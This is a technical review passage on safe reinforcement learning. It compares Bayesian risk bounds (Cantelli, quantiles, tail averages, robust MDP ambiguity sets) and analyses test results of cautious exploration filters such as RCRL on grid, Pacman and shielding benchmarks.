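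For a bound with confidence C, set 1/(1 + v²) equal to 1 − C. This gives v = √(C/(1 − C)), so with probability at least C the risk is no more than

Φ = mean + √(variance × C / (1 − C)).

The confidence level therefore determines how many standard deviations the bound lies above the mean: 1.7 at 75% confidence, 3 at 90%, 4.4 at 95% and almost 10 at 99%. The formula can give bounds above 100%, which are uninformative. For example, for a single step under the prior (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the 99% confidence bound on the risk of a fall is 182%.

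No smaller bound would hold for every belief with the same mean and variance. Suppose there is a probability of just over 10% that a bridge makes the robot slip on 20% of its steps, and otherwise the robot never slips on it. The mean slip rate is about 2% and the standard deviation is about 6 percentage points, so the 90% bound is about 20%. Any bound below 20% would be too low with probability over 10%. Ion and colleagues show that only beliefs of this kind, with all their weight on two values, reach the bound exactly.

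### The gap between the bound and the exact quantile

Beliefs made of counts are usually much smoother than that. For a single step, the exact answer is the 90% quantile of the belief, the value that the risk stays below with probability 90%. A hazard with one count against b counts for everything else has the belief Beta(1, b), and its quantile at confidence C is

1 − (1 − C)^(1/b).

The three beliefs in the table are those about one particular slip under the three priors that Mitta and colleagues gave their robot.

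| Belief | Mean | Exact 90% quantile | Cantelli bound at 90% | Probability that the risk is below the Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 4) | 20% | 44% | 69% | 99.1% |
| Beta(1, 15) | 6.25% | 14% | 24% | 98.3% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 98.2% |

A designer who asks for 90% confidence here gets at least 98%. Φ is the lowest risk level that the mean and variance alone can justify, but the counts contain more information than those two values. Mitta and colleagues describe Φ more strongly, as the lowest risk level at which the agent can have the required confidence.

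One way to use some of this information is to assume the belief has a single peak. Ion and colleagues prove that the right-hand side of Cantelli's inequality can then be multiplied by 4/9, provided that v is at least √(5/3). At 90% confidence, the bound drops from 3 standard deviations above the mean to 1.86, which gives 50%, 17% and 2.8% for the three beliefs. All three have a single peak, at zero. The sharper formula does not apply to a belief that a door is either locked or open, because that belief has two peaks. A risk over several steps would need its own argument.

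The convergence theorem for ρ̄ suggests treating the belief as normal, which puts the 90% bound only 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. For these beliefs, that bound is slightly too low, and the error grows with the confidence level. For Beta(1, 99) at 99%, the normal formula gives 3.3%, while the exact quantile is 4.5%. Cantelli's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary, but for a single step that bound is never too low.

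### A theorem with approximate inputs

That assurance requires the exact mean and variance. Mitta and colleagues derive the inequality for the exact values in their appendix, but substitute the approximations ρ̄ and V̄ in the main text. This makes Φ an approximation too, as they acknowledge in the abstract, so the probability that the risk lies below Φ may be less than C.

On the inner square with all counts at 1, the 90% bound on the two-step risk is 17.9% with the first-order variance and 20.0% with the exact variance. The true 90% quantile is only about 10%, so the first-order bound holds easily even though it leaves out some of the variance. Cantelli's inequality is often loose enough to make up for this error. With a threshold of 19%, however, the filter would allow the move under the first-order variance and block it under the exact one.

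There is less slack when a belief is close to having only two values. Suppose the robot falls if and only if two planks are both rotten, and it gives each plank an independent 35% chance of being rotten. The risk is then 100% with probability 12%, so a valid 90% bound has to be 100%, but the first-order variance gives a bound of only 83%. Dirichlet beliefs with substantial counts are not like this, but a designer's belief about a few yes-or-no facts might be.

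### The price in observations

A loose bound makes the agent collect more evidence before the filter accepts an action. Suppose the robot starts with a Beta(1, 4) belief about a hazard and needs to show that the hazard's probability is at most 1%. After n trials without a slip, the belief is Beta(1, 4 + n). The table gives the smallest n that is enough, including for two methods that use no prior.

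| Method | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quantile, starting from Beta(1, 4) | 226 | 295 | 455 |
| Cantelli bound, starting from Beta(1, 4) | 395 | 531 | 1,090 |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 11,513 | 14,979 | 23,026 |

Cantelli's inequality requires 75% more trials than the exact quantile at 90% confidence and 140% more at 99%. The extra trials also make a slip more likely. If the true hazard is 0.1%, the robot has an 80% chance of completing the exact quantile's 226 trials without a slip, but only a 67% chance of completing the 395 required by Cantelli's inequality. A single slip raises the number of clean trials needed at 90% confidence to 383 with the exact quantile and 618 with Cantelli's inequality.

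The Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest hazard that would still give n clean trials a probability of at least 10%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.1. The Bayesian quantile solves the same equation with n + 4 in place of n, so the prior has the same effect as exactly four more clean trials. The two values are nearly the same, but their guarantees differ because the first is a confidence bound and the second is a credible bound.

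*One Hundred Probability and Statistics Inequalities* (2021) states Hoeffding's inequality for sums of independent bounded quantities, with a free parameter. With the best choice of that parameter, the probability that a hazard's observed frequency in n independent trials is at least ε below its true rate is at most exp(−2nε²). This formula is the same for common and rare hazards, even though the observed frequency of a rare hazard varies much less. To show with 90% confidence that a hazard's rate is at most 0.1%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.15 million trials without an occurrence, while the exact binomial bound requires 2,302.

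### Quantiles from sampled environments

For risks over more than one step, the agent can estimate the quantile from sampled environments, as Valdettaro and Faisal do for the mean and variance. If the agent samples a thousand environments and sorts their risks from lowest to highest, the 900th value estimates the 90% quantile. This method doesn't use the mean or variance, so it avoids the errors in approximating them and the slack in Cantelli's inequality.

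Sampling adds its own error. With N draws, the share of the belief below the estimated quantile has a standard deviation of about √(C(1 − C)/N). At 90% confidence this is 0.9 percentage points for a thousand draws and 0.3 for ten thousand. On the inner square, where the true bound is about 10%, the corresponding errors in the estimated bound are roughly 0.6 and 0.2 points. At 99% confidence the estimate depends on the few highest draws, so the agent needs more draws.

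If underestimating the risk is the main concern, the agent can choose a higher draw. The 917th of a thousand is at or above the true 90% quantile with more than 95% probability. With only 29 draws, the highest has the same property, though it will often be far too high.

On the bridge, a two-step risk involves at most six state-action pairs, so a thousand draws for each of five actions requires at most 30,000 small Dirichlet samples before each move. Cantelli's formula, unlike sampling, gives the same answer each time, which may matter to anyone checking why the filter blocked an action.

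### Averaging over the tail

Even an exact quantile does not measure how bad the remaining cases are. Suppose the slip rate on each of two bridges is 1% with probability 92%. With the remaining 8% probability, it is 2% on the first bridge and 100% on the second. The 90% quantile is 1% on both bridges.

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), separates them. At confidence C, it is the average risk over the worst 1 − C of the belief:

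CVaR = [1 / (1 − C)] × the integral from C to 1 of q(u) du,

where q(u) is the quantile at confidence u. The worst 10% of the belief has an average slip rate of 1.8% on the first bridge and 80.2% on the second. A tail average is never lower than the quantile at the same confidence, so keeping it under a threshold keeps the quantile under the threshold too.

For the beliefs Beta(1, 4), Beta(1, 15) and Beta(1, 99), the tail averages at 90% are 55%, 20% and 3.3%, which lie between the exact quantiles and the Cantelli bounds. With exact inputs, Φ is an upper bound on the tail average as well as the quantile, so its margin above the quantile gives some protection against the cases beyond it. To prove the bound, let I be 1 in the worst 1 − C of cases and 0 otherwise. The tail average exceeds the mean by the covariance of the risk and I, divided by 1 − C. That covariance is at most the product of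 their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of I is √(C(1 − C)). Dividing this product by 1 − C gives the margin that Cantelli's formula adds to the mean.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the tail average over a posterior in the same way for rewards. It computes a policy's expected return in each possible environment, then averages those returns over the environments where they are lowest. Randomness within an environment affects this average only through the expected return. The m-step risk is also an expected value, of an outcome that equals 1 if the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

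### Chance and ignorance in one tail

In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) take the tail average of the return itself, so that bad luck and an unfavourable environment both count. They show that this average equals the expected return against an imaginary opponent who can make bad environments, and bad transitions within each environment, more probable. For a 5% tail, the opponent can multiply the probability of any combination of environment and history by at most 20. For example, it could make a bad environment four times as probable and a bad run of transitions within it five times as probable.

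The tail average suits harm that comes in degrees, such as lost money or delay, but is much less useful when an outcome is either safe or unsafe. If the probability of harm, averaged over the belief, is p, then the tail average at confidence C is p/(1 − C), capped at 1. A hazard whose probability is known to be 6.25% and one whose probability has the belief Beta(1, 15) both give 62.5% at 90% confidence, so the result doesn't reflect how uncertain the agent is about the probability of harm.

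Rigter and colleagues tested their planner on a betting game with six rounds. The agent starts with 10 units of money, and the average chance of losing a bet under its prior is 1 in 11. Each result below comes from 2,000 episodes, with the true odds drawn from the prior, so the prior was correct by construction.

| Planner | Average final money | Average over the worst 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the expected return | 59.4 | 0 |
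| Optimises the 3% tail in the averaged environment | 15.7 | 0 |
| Optimises the 3% tail under the full belief | 10.0 | 9.98 |

They explain that the second planner fails because the averaged environment makes repeated losses look too rare. Under their prior, the probability of losing three bets in a row is 0.08% in the averaged environment but 3.5% under the full belief, because one loss is strong evidence that the odds are bad. The third planner avoids this failure by hardly betting.

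In a second test, a car had to navigate roads with unknown travel times. Planning for the worst 3% of outcomes raised the average return in those cases from 5.6 to 23.5 but lowered the overall average from 50.2 to 29.6. The planner has to recompute the posterior throughout its search, which rules out complex priors. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with the horizon.

The theory behind this kind of planning, which adds the remaining size of the tail to the state and then works backwards, also has a flaw. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove that this recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy but can overestimate the best return that any policy can achieve. This is because the recursion picks the best action separately for each way the opponent might change the probabilities,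 whereas the agent should commit to a policy before the opponent chooses. Hau and colleagues say the flaw affects the method of Rigter and colleagues. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to the difference between a policy's value in the recursion and its actual tail average.

The scores in the two tests come from simulated episodes, so this error could not have inflated them. It also doesn't affect an m-step risk whose later actions are fixed, because calculating that risk only requires evaluating a policy. But a filter that used this recursion to search for the safest policy could approve an action based on a policy that does not exist.

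### Separate measures for chance and ignorance

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses an inner risk measure to summarise chance within each possible environment and an outer one to summarise the results over the posterior. The paper's example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the true distribution of incomes. A single tail average would mix low incomes with pessimistic guesses about the distribution. With two measures, the policymaker can calculate the average income of the poorest 5% under each possible distribution, then average over the less favourable half of those distributions. For an unsafe state, the natural choice is an ordinary expectation as the inner measure and a tail average as the outer one, which gives the tail average of the m-step risk.

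Han and colleagues require both measures to be coherent, which means, among other things, that the measure of a sum of two risks must not exceed the sum of their separate measures. Tail averages meet this condition, but quantiles can violate it. Suppose two independent hazards each have an 8% chance of carrying a 20% risk and otherwise carry none. The 90% quantile of each risk is zero, but there is a 15% chance that at least one hazard carries a risk, so the 90% quantile of their sum is 20%. A designer who adds up quantile bounds for several hazards could conclude that there is no risk. The tail averages are 16% each, and their total of 32% exceeds the tail average of the sum, which is about 21%.

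Their method applies the outer measure again at every step, which allows an exact backward recursion but makes the result more cautious. On the inner square with all counts at 1, the tail average of the whole two-step risk is about 17% at 90% confidence. Taking a tail average at each step gives 55% × 55%, or 30%. This is higher because it combines the worst tenth of both slip rates, which has only a 1% probability under the robot's independent beliefs. The recursive figure is a usable measure of caution, but it is not the average risk over the worst 10% of environments.

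Han and colleagues estimate the outer measure by sampling from the posterior. The cost of each pass over the environment grows in proportion to

actions × draws × states × (states × log states + log draws).

For the bridge with a thousand draws, this comes to roughly 5 billion basic operations if any square might follow any other, and about 30 million if the agent knows that only five squares can follow any given square.

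They tested the method on a game in which the agent bets on the number of heads in ten coin tosses. They trained the agent with coins that landed heads 60% of the time, then evaluated it with other coins whose chance of heads ranged from 30% to 90%. An outer tail average led to lower worst-case costs than an outer mean. The choice made no noticeable difference to the policy the agent eventually learned for the training coins, as one would expect when the posterior narrows and its tail moves towards its mean.

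With an ordinary expectation inside, the more cautious outer tail average led to losses of 401 and 190 in the two tests on historical option prices, compared with 96 and 99 for the outer mean. Two price histories are too few to show which version is better in general, and they may not have included the kind of event that a tail average guards against.

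## Filtering actions by their bound, and what happened in tests

Mitta and colleagues use the Cantelli bound inside a complete learning algorithm, Risk-aware Cautious RL (RCRL). RCRL extends "safe padding", a method described in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020). An early version of RCRL appeared in a workshop paper, *Risk-Aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2022), which described the aim as keeping safety violations bounded at every point during learning.

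### Two learners

RCRL has one learner for reward and one for risk. The reward learner uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The cautious learner keeps the Dirichlet counts and ignores reward. Each step goes as follows:

1. The cautious learner computes the mean risk, its approximate variance and the bound Φ for every action in the current state.
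2. The filter keeps the actions whose Φ is at most Φmax.
3. If no action passes, the filter keeps only the action with the lowest mean risk, or several if they tie.
4. The agent picks one of the remaining actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T). With a low temperature T it nearly always picks the action with the highest Q, and with a high one its choice is nearly even. This rule is called softmax selection.
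5. The agent takes the action and observes the next state s′ and the reward r. The cautious learner adds 1 to the count for s′, and the reward learner replaces Q(s, a) with (1 − μ) × Q(s, a) + μ × (r + γ × the highest Q in s′).

In the tests, the learning rate μ was 0.85 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. The highest Q in s′ may belong to an action that the filter would block there, so the reward learner can overvalue a state. The filter uses nothing from the reward learner, so Mitta and colleagues expect it to work with other reinforcement learning methods, though they tested it only with Q-learning.

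### A confidence requirement that falls with visits

The required confidence C(n) depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited the current state. It starts below 1 and falls towards 0 as n grows. Mitta and colleagues lower it because the agent may have to try actions it is less sure about in order to find the best policy.

Under the weak prior (12, 1, 1, 1, 1), the step away from the drop has a mean risk of 7.4% and a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The bound Φ is 26% when C is 90%, 14% when C is 50% and 7.4% when C is 0. If Φmax is 10%, the filter blocks this step at first but allows it once C has fallen to about 15%, even if the robot has learned nothing new about the step. This can happen because n counts visits to the square, not trials of the action. A robot that always walks straight on from a square also lowers the confidence it needs for stepping sideways there.

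In the long run, Φ equals the mean risk, and the filter only checks whether that mean is at most Φmax. Although the confidence level is then zero, the check still gives some assurance: for a single slip with the belief Beta(1, 15), the probability that the true risk is below the mean is 62%. But like Moldovan and Abbeel's δ, a limit on the mean doesn't distinguish risk due to chance from risk due to ignorance. Mitta and colleagues do not state which schedule C(n) they used in their tests, so the confidence level for their results is unknown.

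### When no action passes

Mitta and colleagues call the fallback in step 3 "safety mode". It lets the agent keep moving, and it matches their definition of risk, which assumes the agent retreats after a risky step. But no bound applies to it. The least risky action available may still be very dangerous, and the fallback compares only mean risks, so it selects an untested action with a mean risk of 6% over a familiar one with a risk of 7%.

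On the bridge, even a robot that knows the slip rates needs the fallback. With the true probabilities, the safest action from an edge square has a two-step risk of 1.03%, so a threshold of 1% rules out every action there, including standing still. An algorithm with this fallback can keep violations rare but cannot guarantee that every action it takes has a risk below Φmax.

### The bridge test

The robot starts in a corner of the 20 by 20 grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An episode ends when it reaches the goal, enters an unsafe state or has taken 400 steps. The shortest crossing takes 22 steps. The risk horizon is two steps, which is as far as the robot can see. Mitta and colleagues ran one version with five actions and another with nine, adding the diagonal moves. In both, the intended move fails 4% of the time. They compared RCRL with Q-learning with a penalty for unsafe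 states.

The table gives averages over ten runs. The flat, weak and informative priors have counts of 1, 12 and 96 for the intended move. The remaining episodes reached the step limit.

| Prior and Φmax | Episodes | Crossings, 5 actions | Failures, 5 actions | Crossings, 9 actions | Failures, 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 299.1 | 173.4 |
| Flat, 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 348.9 | 523.2 |
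| Weak, 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 444.7 | 38.9 |
| Weak, 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Informative, 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 391.7 | 15.4 |
| Informative, 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 430.0 | 2.2 |
| Q-learning with penalty | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 367.9 | 1,119.2 |

With five actions, Q-learning failed in 66% of its episodes and hardly ever crossed the bridge in the first 500. It found a near-optimal route in only about half the runs, after 300 to 1,500 episodes. RCRL found such a route in every run within about 300 episodes, leaving aside the flat prior with the 1% threshold. Mitta and colleagues explain that a fall ends the episode, so an agent that falls less often sees more of the grid and reaches the reward sooner.

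The comparison with Q-learning favours RCRL, which can observe unsafe squares before entering them and, in most settings, starts with a prior weighted towards the environment's true dynamics. Q-learning has neither advantage. The tests do not include a fairer baseline that has the same observations and prior but filters on mean risk alone. Such a baseline would show how much the variance and the Cantelli bound contribute.

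The tests also do not measure how often the bound held. This would be easy to check in a simulator, where the true risk of every allowed action can be calculated and compared with Φ. The failure counts cannot replace this check because they include falls during the fallback and cover whole episodes of at least 22 steps, while Φmax limits the risk of one action over two steps.

### Why the more accurate prior was less safe

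With five actions and a threshold of 1%, the informative prior led to 14.4 failures and the weak prior to 0.5, even though the informative prior's means are the true slip rates. The difference comes from squares near the edge. The next table gives the mean two-step risk at the start of learning for a robot one square in from an edge square.

| First action | Flat prior | Weak prior | Informative prior |
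|---|---|---|---|
| Move onto the edge square | 4.0% | 4.7% | 0.96% |
| Any other action | 4.0% | 0.39% | 0.01% |

Once C(n) is close to zero, a 1% threshold lets the robot with the informative prior move onto the edge square, because the estimated risk of 0.96% is just under the limit. With the weak prior, the estimate for the same move is 4.7%, so the filter blocks it. Mitta and colleagues' maps of visited squares are consistent with this. The robot with the informative prior regularly used a square next to the drop, while the one with the weak prior went one square further before turning.

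The filter worked correctly in both cases. With the informative prior, it allowed risks that the designer had declared acceptable, and over many steps some of them led to falls. The weak prior overestimated the slips, which had much the same effect as a stricter threshold.

A designer who wants fewer falls can lower the threshold instead. At 0.33%, the filter also blocks the move onto the edge under the informative prior, and failures dropped to 1.1. The robot with this prior still crossed the bridge more often than the one with the weak prior, and it found a near-optimal route within 150 episodes instead of about 300. An accurate prior therefore helps, but how safe it makes the agent depends on the threshold.

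### How a strict threshold stops learning

The flat prior with a threshold of 1% did worst among the RCRL settings with five actions. The robot crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in the first 500 episodes, and more than half of the runs had not found a near-optimal route after 1,500.

Suppose this robot arrives one square in from the edge for the first time. Every action has a mean risk of 4%, so none passes, and the fallback picks one at random because they are tied. Say it picks "stay" and the robot stays put. The count for staying rises to 2, which lowers the estimated chance of slipping onto the edge from 1/5 to 1/6 and the mean risk of staying to 3.3%. The other actions remain at 4%. The fallback now picks "stay" on every visit, and each success lowers the estimated risk of staying further. After 15 successes the mean risk of staying is down to 1%, and "stay" is the only action that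 can pass the filter.

In the tests, one robot visited a single square far more often than any other because it had chosen to stay there the first time, and it left only when it slipped. With five actions, a threshold of 33% avoided this problem. That threshold is just above the 32% mean risk that the flat prior gives to every move from an edge square, so the filter eventually lets the robot try all of those moves.

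With nine actions, three of the possible moves from an edge square lead over the drop. Under the flat prior, the two-step risk of every move is then 44%, which is above the threshold. Failures rose from 54.2 to 173.4.

A similar calculation probably explains the weak prior's 17.6 crossings with nine actions and a 1% threshold. With a count of 12 for the intended move and 1 for each of the other eight, the estimated chance of slipping over the drop from an edge square is 15%. One square further in, even the safest action has a mean risk of 15% × 15%, or about 2.3%, compared with 0.39% in the five-action version. The filter therefore blocks every action there too, and 468 of the 500 episodes ran out of steps. Mitta and colleagues suggest only that the threshold may have been too low.

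They describe the endless repetition as specific to their algorithm with a flat prior and an overly strict threshold, but they consider a second effect unavoidable. If the initial belief puts a useful action above the threshold, the agent never tests it. They think the filter is working as intended here, because an agent that must stay safe has to leave parts of its environment unexplored. That seems right when the action is dangerous, but the filter also blocks safe actions that the agent merely lacks data about, which prevents it from collecting that data.

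### The same problem in later tests

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a different filter in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent is given the states that can follow each action but has to estimate the probabilities, in most versions as intervals. The filter has a risk threshold of 5% and normally looks 100 steps ahead. They tested 21 configurations on five simulated environments, with 100 runs of each, and compared them with an unfiltered agent and a filter given the true probabilities.

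In one environment, an ant has to walk around a predator. One version of the filter uses single estimates and starts with equal weights on all possible next states, much like RCRL with a flat prior. With this filter, the ant almost never left the area around its starting point. Filters based on cautious intervals let the ant reach the goal, but only along a few narrow paths.

In an aircraft task, a more cautious filter did not always produce a safer policy. The agent found an imperfect route early and collected data about it, and the filter then kept the agent on that route because less explored alternatives looked riskier. The repetition on the bridge therefore looks like an extreme case of a general problem.

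Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the filter on 5% of its steps and choose at random among all actions. Without these steps, the agent stopped trying new actions once the filter had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five environments. No bound applies to the random steps. That may be acceptable in a simulator but is hard to justify for a robot near a drop.

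They also recorded how often the filters used the fallback, which Mitta and colleagues did not report. Their agent collects data for 1,000 episodes before the filter's first update. Until then, the cautious filters relied mainly on the fallback because every action looked unsafe. In four environments, most versions needed only one or two updates before they usually chose actions by the threshold instead. This took longer in the aircraft task because the agent needed more data to learn the behavior of another plane that moves randomly.

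Missing knowledge lowered the agent's reward even when the filter kept it safe. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a filter, 4.5% with the fully informed filter and about 4% with the learning filter. The agent's average reward was 8.27 with the learning filter and 19.86 with the informed one.

Two of the researchers behind RCRL have since worked on methods that do not use its kind of belief. Hasanbeig helped lead *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig et al., 2024), which drops the learned environment model because "a model-based agent tends to agree with itself", especially early in learning. The method trains the agent on a series of increasingly risky tasks and penalises the agent when it breaks a safety rule, so it does not bound the risk of an action.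 Abate co-wrote *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026), whose filter guards against a whole set of transition probabilities.

### Looking further ahead

Mitta and colleagues also tested RCRL on a small Pacman game with about 4,000 states. Pacman has to collect two pieces of food while a ghost chases it. The ghost moves towards Pacman 90% of the time and at random otherwise. The prior was flat, Φmax was 33%, and Pacman could see three steps ahead. They ran one agent with a risk horizon of two steps and one with three, and stopped each once it had won more than 75% of all its episodes.

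| Agent | Episodes | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCRL, horizon 2 | 311 | 234 | 77 |
| RCRL, horizon 3 | 275 | 207 | 68 |
| Q-learning with penalty | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

The contrast with Q-learning is large. The difference between the horizons is weak evidence, because each result comes from a single run. The stopping rule also fixes the share of losses at just under 25% for both, so the agent with the longer horizon had fewer losses only because it reached the 75% mark sooner. Mitta and colleagues suggest that it may have progressed faster because it avoided dangerous positions earlier, or because the longer horizon raised all the risk estimates and so acted like a stricter threshold.

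Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon much more, and their results fit both explanations. Near the gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward also fell from 24.61 to 1.24, as it would with a stricter threshold.

In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With every horizon from 6 to 75 steps, it took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe. This looks more like foresight, since the shorter horizons had all given the same result. RCRL could not look that far ahead because its horizon is limited by how far the agent can see.

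### A belief about whole episodes

In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2020) model uncertainty about a single number, the probability that an entire episode satisfies the safety constraint. They do not model transition probabilities. With a uniform prior, the belief after s safe episodes and v unsafe ones is Beta(s + 1, v + 1). The agent's confidence is the share of this belief that lies above the required probability.

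In one of their tests, at least 85% of episodes had to be safe, with 98% confidence. Under this belief, 24 safe episodes in a row are enough, because 1 − 0.85²⁵ is about 98.3%. The calculation needs no Taylor expansion or Cantelli bound, and it covers the whole episode, no matter how long the chain of events leading to harm is.

The confidence does not block actions. It sets a weight

λ = max(0, confidence − required confidence) / (1 − required confidence),

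and the agent learns to maximise λ × reward − (1 − λ) × cost, where the cost counts violations. While the confidence is too low, λ is zero and the agent works only on reducing violations. To learn, it makes 20 slightly altered copies of a small neural network, runs one episode with each, and shifts the network towards the copies that did better.

In the test with the 85% requirement, the agent had to stay close to a randomly moving particle without getting too close. Over 60,000 episodes, the share of safe episodes settled just above the requirement. Belzner and Wirsing also froze the policy every 1,000 episodes and checked it separately. Confidence in the frozen policies generally rose, but learning could still produce policies that broke the requirement.

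In a second test, the agent had to cross a 5 by 5 grid with a moving obstacle and stay safe in 90% of episodes. It met this requirement easily, because the quickest route to the target also left the least time for a collision.

They compared their rule with a simpler one that uses the observed share of safe episodes in place of the confidence, and the required probability in place of the required confidence. The simpler rule was safer than necessary and earned less reward. They attribute the difference to the Bayesian treatment, but part of it may come from the formula. If 90% of episodes are safe and the requirement is 85%, the simpler rule sets λ to one third no matter how much data the agent has, whereas under their rule λ approaches 1 as evidence accumulates that the requirement is met.

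Belzner and Wirsing acknowledge that the confidence calculated during learning is hard to interpret, because the policy keeps changing while the counts include episodes from its earlier versions. In the grid test, early failures made the agent underestimate how safe it had become. The calculation is sound for a frozen policy because its episodes all come from the same distribution. The method does not guarantee safety during learning, since the agent finds out that a policy is unsafe by running it and counting the violations.

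## Worst-case bounds over a set of plausible transition probabilities

The bounds so far come from the mean, variance or quantiles of a belief about risk. Another approach replaces the belief with an ambiguity set, a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high probability. The agent then calculates risk as if an adversary chose the worst member of the set at every step. An MDP with such a set in place of exact probabilities is called a robust MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to 1973, though the field only became active in the mid-2000s.

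### The recursion against an adversary

A row is the list of next-state probabilities for one state and one action. Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of plausible rows for action a in state s. The worst-case risk ρ⁺ has the same starting values as the mean risk. For a safe state,

ρ⁺ₙ₊₁(s, a) = the maximum over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [the sum over s′ of p(s′) × ρ⁺ₙ(s′)],

ρ⁺ₙ(s) = the minimum over a of ρ⁺ₙ(s, a).

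The only change from the recursion for the mean risk is that the worst row in the set replaces the average row.

The result is a valid bound whenever the set contains the true row for every state and action. With no steps left, the true risk and the worst-case risk are equal. Suppose that with n steps left, the true risk is at most ρ⁺ₙ(s′) in every state s′. With n + 1 steps left, the true risk of taking action a in state s is the average of the next states' true risks under the true row. That is at most the average of their worst-case risks under the same row. Since the true row is in the set, this average is at most the maximum over the set, which is ρ⁺ₙ₊₁(s, a). The argument applies when the agent's later actions minimise the worst-case risk.

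The bound therefore holds for all states, actions and horizons at once, with at least the probability that the set contains the true transition probabilities. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) proves the corresponding result for discounted rewards, where the adversary minimizes the reward. The result is a confidence bound if the probability of containment is over repeated draws of the data, and a credible bound if it is over the posterior.

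### Three sets for the same data

Petrik and Russell compare three ways to build the set. The first two produce a ball, which contains all rows within some distance of a central estimate. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it is never more than 2.

The Hoeffding region is centred on the observed frequencies and needs no prior. For S states, A actions, n observations of the row and a total error probability δ, its radius is

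√((2/n) × ln(S × A × 2^S / δ)).

The factor 2^S appears because the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to every subset of next states. It makes the number of observations needed for each row grow roughly in proportion to the number of states.

The Bayesian credible region is a ball centred on the posterior mean. Its radius is the smallest for which the row of transition probabilities has a posterior probability below δ/(S × A) of lying outside the ball. This radius has no general formula, so Petrik and Russell draw rows from the posterior, sort them by their distance from the mean and use the 1 − δ/(S × A) quantile of the distances as the radius.

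The third method, robustification with sensible value functions (RSVF), uses the fact that a set can give a valid bound without containing the true row. A set that contains the true row gives a valid bound for every possible assignment of risks to the next states, but the recursion uses only one assignment. It is enough for the set to contain a row that gives at least as high a risk as the true row under that assignment.

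The difficulty is that the assignment depends on the set and the set depends on the assignment. RSVF deals with this by repetition:

1. Start with a guess at the values of the next states.
2. For each state and action, use posterior samples to find the quantile of the average value at the required confidence.
3. Build the smallest ball that reaches this quantile for every list of values found so far.
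4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new list of values.
5. Stop if the balls are also sufficient for the new list. Otherwise add it and go back to step 2.

Petrik and Russell prove that the bound is valid if the procedure stops, but the procedure may not stop. They suggest using the credible region for any state and action that still fails the test after a fixed number of rounds. The argument holds only for credible bounds, because it treats the data, and therefore the computed values, as fixed.

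In one example, an action leads to one of three states with true probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. The agent has seen these outcomes 3, 2 and 5 times and has a prior count of 1 for each. After these ten observations, with δ at 10%, the Hoeffding radius is about 1.05, which is more than half the largest possible distance.

Suppose the second state is unsafe and the other two are harmless. Within a ball of radius ψ, the adversary can raise the unsafe state's probability by up to ψ/2.

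| Set | Radius | Worst-case risk of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding region | 1.05 | 72% |
| Hoeffding region, order of the next states known | 0.95 | 67% |
| Bayesian credible region | 0.62 | 54% |
| RSVF | 0 | 47% |
| Posterior mean, no guarantee | – | 23% |

The second row uses a smaller Hoeffding region that Petrik and Russell derive for problems where the designer can rank the next states from best to worst in advance. Its formula has S in place of 2^S. The RSVF radius is zero because a single row of transition probabilities is enough when the recursion uses only one assignment of risks. The RSVF bound is the posterior quantile of the probability of the unsafe state.

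### How often the bounds failed

Petrik and Russell tested the sets on simulated data, drawing the true probabilities from the prior so that the prior was correct. In the first test, one action could lead to any of five states, with known values from 1 to 5. They set the confidence level at 95% and generated 200 datasets of each size. The bounds from the Hoeffding and credible regions never failed, while the RSVF bound failed in 5% of cases, as intended. The posterior mean came closest to the true value but gave no meaningful protection.

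A bound that never fails in 200 trials probably has a true failure rate below about 1.5%, so the first two sets were much more cautious than the designer had asked for. The credible region was slightly better than the Hoeffding region when the prior was uninformative, and much better in an inventory problem where the prior described customer demand.

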